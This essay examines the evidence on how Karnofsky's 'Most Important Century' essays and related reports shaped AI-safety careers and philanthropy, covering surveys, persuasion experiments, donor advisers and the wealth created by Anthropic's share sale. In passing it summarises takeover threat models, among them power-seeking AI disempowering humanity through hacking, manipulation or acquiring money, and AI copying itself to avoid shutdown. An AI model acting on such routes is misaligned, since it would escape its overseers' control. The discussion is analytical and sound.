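In 2023 Open Philanthropy surveyed people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. The respondents included staff at AI companies and policy organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers. Open Philanthropy asked them to name, without a list to choose from, the four influences that had mattered most to their careers. Asya, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, has published the most common answers, some of which appear below.

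| Influence | People who named it (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
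| Cold Takes | 5 | 2% |

Karnofsky also wrote about other subjects on Cold Takes, so even these five people may not all have meant the series. None of the reports appears among the published answers, which leave out anything with fewer than five mentions. However, the 14 people who named Open Philanthropy could have meant its research, its grants or a job there.

The survey probably came too early to capture the essays' full influence. Open Philanthropy had run a similar survey of about 200 people in late 2020. Eli Rose, who wrote up the results, thought that most of the influences people described dated from 2015 to 2018, two to five years earlier. With the same delay, people answering in 2023 would mostly have described influences from 2018 to 2021, and the first essay appeared only in July 2021.

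Asking people for their top four influences also misses a lot. Open Philanthropy received 867 answers to its version of the question in 2020, and about 62% of them didn't name a particular person, organisation, text or meeting place. Some people listed their own altruism, and a parent could take a place that might otherwise go to a blog post. Open Philanthropy also gave the same people a list of 34 organisations, texts and groups and asked how much each had helped or hindered them. Every item received at least some credit.

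People may also credit the place where they came across an argument rather than its author. Someone who heard Karnofsky on the 80,000 Hours podcast, or argued about his essays in a university group, could reasonably have named 80,000 Hours or the group.

Other features of the surveys should have helped Karnofsky. In 2020, Open Philanthropy mostly invited people its staff or advisers knew, and it could see who gave which answer. If it did the same in 2023, respondents had some reason to be generous to its co-founder. Its grantees did well, as 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Asya's team was funding. Asya cites that figure in a post arguing for more work of this kind. The team spent over $150 million on such work in 2025.

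Even the successful writers had less influence than institutions and conversations. On one measure from 2020, Rose gives organisations about 40% of the credit, direct contact with particular people 30%, written works 15%, and groups and discussion sites 10%. Some of the career stories Asya collected fit this pattern. Ryan, who helps run a training programme for AI safety researchers, met Karnofsky and Cotra at a workshop. Max got to know Cotra during an internship, and she later offered him a job. Books come up too. Someone gave Marius a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university, and he later founded Apollo Research.

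All of this concerns careers, so it's a poor guide to donors. The 2020 respondents first heard of these ideas at age 20 on average, which helps explain why university groups did so well. A rich, middle-aged donor won't join a university group, and can act on an argument without changing jobs.

The survey is more relevant to whether donors had anyone to fund. Rose thought anything that influenced as few as five respondents was worth knowing about, because the field was so small and each of them might do a great deal of good. By that standard, five people listing Cold Takes among their main influences is a decent result for a blog.

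### What specialists thought of the texts

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, tested one of the essays as part of a set of eight introductions to AI safety. They gave the set, which took about three and a half hours to read or watch, to about 28 machine-learning researchers chosen at random from those with papers at three leading conferences. The researchers rated each item from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

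Cotra's essay about the eight-year-old heir came seventh, and the first 37 minutes of a talk by Carlsmith came last. Gates and Burns wanted short materials, so they used the talk instead of Carlsmith's report. The ranking therefore can't show whether specialists find the essay or the report more convincing. The researchers agreed with the essay and the talk about equally, but liked the essay somewhat more. They found the essay roughly as informative as pieces by the well-known AI researchers Stuart Russell and John Schulman.

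A set of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, came first. The readers generally preferred technical pieces by people in their own field. They complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and a lack of empirical evidence. Karnofsky relies on thought experiments and had never worked as an AI researcher, so his essays would probably have annoyed them too.

The study was a small pilot, and the exact ranking means little. A commenter calculated that a gap in liking as large as the one between the top two items would arise by chance about 29% of the time. The researchers, Gates and Burns, also knew who had written each item, and one of the best-rated was a talk by Gates. More importantly, they didn't measure whether anyone became more worried. People can dislike a warning and still be alarmed by it, and another commenter pointed out that the two least popular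 items were perhaps the most direct about existential risk.

Few wealthy donors are machine-learning researchers, and Karnofsky was writing for lay readers. A story about hiring a chief executive may persuade someone who has hired one. But a careful donor will probably ask a specialist for a second opinion, and the specialist may raise these complaints.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) measured changes in belief among 111 AI experts. The experts rated how far they agreed with nine statements, one of which was that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field then randomly assigned each expert a short text to read and asked them to rate the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings, by Russell, Bill Joy (a computer scientist) and Leopold Aschenbrenner (formerly of the Future Fund). The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine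 article on AI that didn't mention existential risk.

Readers became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and they reacted in much the same way to all four texts. Only 87 of the experts continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the study would probably have missed anything but a large effect. The readings also took less than five minutes. The results are a reason not to expect much from sending an expert a short extract, but they provide very little evidence about how the whole series affects a donor who spends a weekend reading it.

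Field also found that experts who knew the vocabulary of AI safety worried more. One of the terms was "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among experts who knew it fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that many sceptics haven't encountered the research. Trammell's point about who finishes long arguments could also explain the gap, since people who find the arguments unconvincing may stop reading before they learn the terms.

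### Sceptics who were asked to read the series

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament partly tested whether participants could persuade each other. For five months, 169 superforecasters and experts exchanged arguments about threats to humanity, and the organisers rewarded persuasive ones. Neither group changed the other's views much. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments and hadn't had enough time to absorb them.

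In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, with fewer people and more time. Open Philanthropy, which later gave the institute a prize for the tournament, paid for the new study. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They asked the sceptics to prepare by reading the "Most Important Century" series and some related texts recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff.

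The two groups then spent eight weeks arguing online and in about 35 hour-long video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours. At the start and the end, everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

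The sceptics' median estimate rose from one in 1,000 to about one in 830, while their average fell. Nearly all the convergence came from the concerned group, six of whom lowered their estimates. Three of those six cited the response of governments and the public to AI as their reason.

This is the nearest thing to an experiment on the series, but it can't isolate the essays' effect, because the sceptics had other texts to read as well and there was no similar group that hadn't read the essays. If the sceptics did the reading before they made their first forecasts, the 0.10% already includes any effect. The effect can't have been large for most of them, though, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose sceptics who in 2022 had put the chance of extinction below 1%, and the median was still far below 1% when the study ended.

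The sceptics' other answers give a good idea of where they stopped accepting the argument. The median sceptic saw a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, compared with a median of 88% in the concerned group. Karnofsky had put the chance of PASTA by 2100 at only about two-thirds. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future, which is very close to Karnofsky's weaker meaning of "most important century". The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

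These readers already believed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century, but they doubted that it would change everything soon afterwards. They tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps. Some expected that a long tail of tasks would still need people, a possibility Karnofsky had listed as a weak point of the series.

Part of the gap also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. The study's definition covers extinction, or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people, or almost no economy, for a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive and the economy running wouldn't count, although that is the outcome in Carlsmith's fifth premise. Ryan Greenblatt raised a similar objection in a comment on Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues' summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration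 on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024). He thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

Unlike these sceptics, donors aren't selected for having already resisted months of argument, so a typical donor should be easier to persuade. But two of the findings probably carry over to donors. The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as an AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown, would change their minds more than theory would. Berger and Moskovitz describe their own changes of mind similarly. Members of both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their views, and wealthy people may well watch one another just as closely.

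A donor might fund AI safety generously even if it accepted the sceptics' low estimate of the risk. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period this century, compared with 32% for the concerned group. One participant wrote that the policy response should be the same at 1% as at 25%, because both risks are far too high.

The sceptics' resistance is also fairly weak evidence that the arguments are bad. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's later check of the 2022 tournament, shows that the superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress. They gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models later reached on three standard tests, while the experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. The superforecasters also expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical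 Olympiad in 2035, and the experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

This doesn't prove the experts right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions settled by mid-2025, which covered subjects including climate change and nuclear war.

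### A talk for newcomers

People who know less about the subject seem to change their minds more easily. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience had another 13 minutes for questions.

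Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compare the answers that 89 members of the audience gave beforehand and afterwards. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though most people didn't change their answer. The size of the change depended heavily on how much people already knew:

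| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had never heard the arguments before. All the groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up with people who knew more. After an hour, the newcomers were more worried than the experts and noticeably more confident in their answers than before. The experts' change amounts to two people out of ten, which could easily be chance.

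The study has no comparison group, and one of its two authors was the speaker. Attendees answered right after the talk, when some may have felt they ought to sound more worried, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. They had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. The audience's median estimate was around 50% before Soares began, whereas the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey answered 5% to a similar question.

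Some of these flaws matter less for donors than they would in a study of the general public. A wealthy person at a private briefing on AI risk has also chosen to be there, often knows little about the subject and hears a committed speaker make the case. In these respects, the Harvard audience is a better model for donors than the superforecasters are. It is a worse model for Karnofsky's readers, who had no speaker and had to get through some 200 pages.

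Agreeing with a speaker is also much easier than funding the work. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96% did. Kestin and Soares didn't ask whether anyone in the audience had given money to reduce that risk, or planned to.

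## Donor advisers, new donors and the guides written for them

Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy advise wealthy people on their giving, and both recommend grants to reduce the risks from AI. Neither mentions Karnofsky's essays or Open Philanthropy's reports in its public posts about this work, although Founders Pledge's full study borrows from one of the reports. Since Anthropic went public in November 2026, there has also been a large new group of potential donors who grew rich by building AI and don't need to read an essay to know that it matters.

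### Founders Pledge

Founders Pledge works with entrepreneurs who have promised money to charity. Its researcher Tom Barnes wrote a 140-page technical report on AI and a condensed version for busier readers, and announced both in June 2024 in *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024). He had joined Founders Pledge in September 2021, the month Karnofsky's series ended. According to Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, he spent part of 2024 working on AI policy inside the British government and left convinced that governments weren't prepared.

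In his summary for donors, he writes that highly capable general AI is likely within a couple of decades and could come within a few years. He argues that it could cause a catastrophe, that companies are racing to build it without enough caution, and that governments lack the resources to stop them. He concludes that philanthropists should step in, and his argument doesn't involve settling the galaxy.

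When asked what he meant by "advanced AI", Barnes said he meant effectively the same thing as "transformative AI", the term Open Philanthropy's researchers had used. His full report also uses Carlsmith's term "power-seeking APS systems" and considers whether such systems would permanently disempower humanity, which is Carlsmith's fifth premise. It lists ways they might try, including hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and inventing new technology. Karnofsky discussed similar ideas in his essay on how AI could defeat humanity, but Barnes's wording suggests he was working from Carlsmith's report.

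The most detailed criticism came from Matthew Barnett, in comments on the Founders Pledge post. Barnes's condensed report compares AI companies to chemical firms that pollute a river, because they keep the profits while everyone shares the harm. Barnett replied that human extinction would kill the developers too, so a rational and fully informed company might have no reason to race. He thinks the main problem is ignorance, since nobody can easily predict what AI will do once it is widely used. Barnett's view might lead a donor to pay for research into AI's likely effects rather than campaigns to regulate or tax its development, which might fit Barnes's view better.

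Barnett is right that developers share the risk, but they bear very little of it. Suppose a company with 5,000 staff rushes, raising the chance of extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that is 80 million expected deaths, of which 50 are among its staff. The company could reasonably judge the risk worth taking for itself and still be wrong to impose it on everyone else.

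He also disputed the claim that people must get alignment right on the first try. He expected the first general AI systems to be too weak to take over, which would give developers many chances to learn from their mistakes. And he argued that AI systems with unusual goals might pursue them through trade and the law, as most people do. A donor who found this convincing would assign a lower probability to Carlsmith's fourth premise, that power-seeking systems will do enormous damage.

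Barnes recommends one organisation for each of his four priorities:

- the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, for making the world more resilient
- the Institute for Law and AI, for improving what governments can do
- the Effective Institutions Project, for coordinating the major global players
- FAR AI, for technical safety research

He also invites donations to Founders Pledge's own fund for catastrophic risks. A member who read only the summary would know where to donate, while Karnofsky's readers mostly had to work that out themselves.

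### Longview Philanthropy

Longview Philanthropy mainly advises donors who give more than $1 million a year. It teaches them about AI, biosecurity or nuclear weapons, introduces them to experts and other philanthropists, recommends grants and later assesses the results. In 2025 it added a service for people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety and "already understand the case for AI risk philanthropy". These donors get access to its best grant recommendations and a private fund, but less teaching.

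Longview therefore treats persuading a donor and choosing grants as separate jobs. If its staff use the essays at all, they probably do so when teaching donors, which happens in private. Public posts describe only the format of some of this teaching. Longview has held group sessions for finance professionals and for employees of a technology company, and it offers other groups a presentation with time for questions. These formats are closer to Soares's talk at Harvard than to 200 pages of reading.

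Longview received money from the FTX Future Fund, and one of its two AI grantmakers in early 2025, Zach Freitas-Groff, had won a prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest. Longview can introduce AI risk to donors who have never heard of Open Philanthropy, but because of these ties, its advice isn't an independent check on Open Philanthropy's views.

Longview's pitch is mostly about gaps in funding. It thinks these gaps can make a new donor's dollar several times as valuable as another dollar from an existing donor. For example, some projects can only take money from donors in a particular country, and others need a wider range of supporters. The largest funders are also unlikely to pay for some good projects in full. The series doesn't cover these gaps in its argument, but a donor who already accepts the risk needs to know about them more than they need another forecast.

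The sums are still modest. Longview Philanthropy directed over $50 million in 2025, some of it to work on nuclear weapons. Its public fund raised $1.5 million from 2,171 people, an average of about $690 each.

The stranger parts of the series come up in comments on Longview's work. Longview runs a fund for research on whether AI systems might be sentient, and one commenter complained that most people entering this field never think about von Neumann probes, hypothetical spacecraft that copy themselves and could settle the galaxy. The commenter wanted funders to start from that distant future and work out what to do now. The fund's manager shared the long-term goal but thought that broader research and fieldbuilding were among the best ways to reach it. Karnofsky's essays on digital people deal with a very similar subject, but this was a debate between specialists, and Longview doesn't use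 the subject to attract donors.

### The Foundation Layer

*The Foundation Layer: Philanthropic strategy for the AGI transition* is a guide written for donors, with sections on why philanthropy is needed and how it could reduce AI risk. Donors can act on it through a fund that Tyler John manages at the Effective Institutions Project, one of the four organisations Barnes recommended.

Effective Institutions Project's *The Foundation Layer Fund* lists the guide's five areas for grants. The first is alignment science, to make AI reliably follow instructions. The second is technology to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading and to check whether countries keep to treaties. The third is defence against pandemics created with AI's help. The fourth is preventing a few people from gaining too much power, for instance by auditing models and keeping humans in charge of advanced systems. The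 fifth is the people and infrastructure that the other four require.

The Foundation Layer's list is much more specific than Karnofsky's suggestions in 2021, and closer to a budget. It also covers both sides of his dilemma between caution and competition, since treaty verification could help rivals slow down together, and limits on concentrated power would matter no matter who built advanced AI first.

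| Text | Main claim for a donor | Where a donor can give | Essays or reports named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's series, 2021 | This could be the most important century | Links to places that accept donations | The reports, often |
| Founders Pledge, 2024 | Companies and governments are doing too little about a serious risk | Four organisations and its own fund | Neither in the announcement; Carlsmith's terms in the full report |
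| Longview, 2025 | New donors can fill gaps that large funders leave | Its own funds and private recommendations | Neither in its public posts |
| The Foundation Layer Fund | Five areas need money | The fund itself | Only its own guide |

The later texts are easier to act on, but all three organisations steer donors towards funds they run themselves. Longview also shares reports on its private funds only with donors, partly so it can support confidential or riskier projects. That is a reasonable way to make grants, but it means outsiders can't check the grants. Karnofsky, by contrast, wasn't raising money from his readers, and his main sources were public.

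The Effective Institutions Project was already educating donors. Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance* describes a workshop for funders who planned to give hundreds of millions of dollars to AI research and advocacy in 2024. The project was also preparing a six-session course for donors. Founders Pledge believed at the time that no other organisation was trying to reach large mainstream donors in this way.

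An adviser who wants the original texts can find them on Open Philanthropy's reading list of its staff's key writings on AI. The list puts Karnofsky's Cold Takes posts from 2021 to 2023 under risks, alongside Carlsmith's work, and opens the timelines section with Cotra's report on biological anchors and Davidson's on takeoff.

### The money of 2026

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the AI companies' share sales would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Smith reports that most of this was to come from Anthropic and OpenAI. If donors gave away 10% of it a year, that would be $37 billion. Berger compared this to four or five extra Gates Foundations, though it would be less than a tenth of American giving.

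Anthropic's sale has now happened. Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion worth, and the price valued the whole company at about $1.5 trillion. Three large pools of charitable money depend on its shares, as Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, explains:

| Pool | Estimated value | When it could reach charities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable yet |
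| Shares pledged by employees, plus the company's match | $76 billion at about $95 a share | Many employees can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| 80% of the seven co-founders' shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | Restrictions last up to a year, and the pledges aren't legally binding |

If these donors did give $37 billion a year, each percentage point for AI safety would be $370 million, slightly more than Coefficient Giving's AI grants in 2025. A text that changed their priorities only a little could therefore matter more than anything Karnofsky published in 2021.

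There are reasons to expect less. By the time of Barnes's report, members of Founders Pledge had promised over $10 billion and given more than $950 million, or about a tenth. Some of the rest was presumably not due yet, but the gap shows how long pledges can take to become grants. Donors may also put shares into donor-advised funds, which bring an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on to charities.

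The total also moves with Anthropic's share price. By Canelakes's figures, the first two pools together gain or lose about $1.6 billion for every dollar the price rises or falls, and they lost $12 billion within days of the sale. This gives the new donors an awkward incentive, because paying for a successful campaign to slow down AI companies would probably leave them with less to give away.

Much of the money may go to other causes. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic plans to keep doing most of its safety research in-house and to use the Public Benefit Fund for other giving, perhaps including help for workers who lose out to AI. Charities for global health and animal welfare are also preparing for donations. Fore (2026) reports in *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* that one group of AI workers gave that sum to help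 chickens, pigs and other farmed animals after a popular technology podcast discussed the subject. This is a single case about a different cause, but it is better evidence of a public argument influencing this kind of donor than anything yet recorded for Karnofsky's essays.

### What the new donors already believed

Anthropic calls AI "one of the most consequential technologies in human history" on its website for the share sale. People who have worked there for years have probably heard most of Karnofsky's argument, and they can see AI progress in their own jobs. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism.

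Two of the founders have described how they came to think about charity, and neither account begins with AI. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports Jared Kaplan's recollection of sharing a car with Dario Amodei when they were doctoral students and discussing how to investigate which causes do the most good. Kaplan joked about how little money they had. In 2010 Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog about his donation for the previous year. GiveWell was Karnofsky's charity, so if Karnofsky shaped Amodei's giving, he may well have done so more than a decade before the series.

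Karnofsky credited Amodei with shaping his thinking on AI, so the influence ran at least partly from Amodei to Karnofsky, and the essays can hardly have introduced Amodei to the subject. In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", his own 38-page public essay on the dangers of powerful AI. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount* (2026) discusses it together with the founders' pledge.

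Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, is another of the seven founders, whose pledges average $16 billion each at the sale price. If her share is close to the average and she keeps her pledge, the couple could give away about twice what Coefficient Giving, which Karnofsky helped to found, has directed to all causes since 2014.

In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff attribute much of the growth of philanthropy aimed at extreme AI risks to personal connections and shared culture. They trace it to small communities of transhumanists, rationalists and effective altruists who were close to major donors. For example, Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, then the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. Reading lists and surveys of readers would not capture an introduction like that.

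Many of the new donors are more sure that AI is important than they are about how to spend the money. In 2026, entrants to an essay competition named after the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had to say exactly what they would do if they ran the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. According to the question, reprinted in *Guest Post* on the blog 12 Grams of Carbon, identifying an important cause wasn't enough, and entrants also had to explain how to turn money into impact. Karnofsky's series would not have met that second requirement, and neither would most of the reports.

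### Donors with other reasons to fund AI work

The OpenAI Foundation holds about 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth at least $130 billion. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion, and *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) connects the pledge with the jobs that AI may destroy. The foundation is also completing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", meaning work to help society adapt as fast as AI improves. In *AI 時代のレジリエンス* ("Resilience in the Age of AI"), Zaremba argues for this work by comparing AI with earlier technologies that transformed society. Karnofsky also argued from history, but Zaremba uses the comparison to introduce a programme that already has a budget.

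Other foundations decided to fund work on AI without accepting anything like Karnofsky's thesis. In October 2025 ten of them, including the MacArthur Foundation, formed a coalition called Humanity AI and committed $500 million over five years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) describes their aim as reducing wealthy developers' control over the technology. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, argued that a handful of companies shouldn't make such important decisions for everyone. A donor can agree with him whether or not they expect AI to ever automate science.
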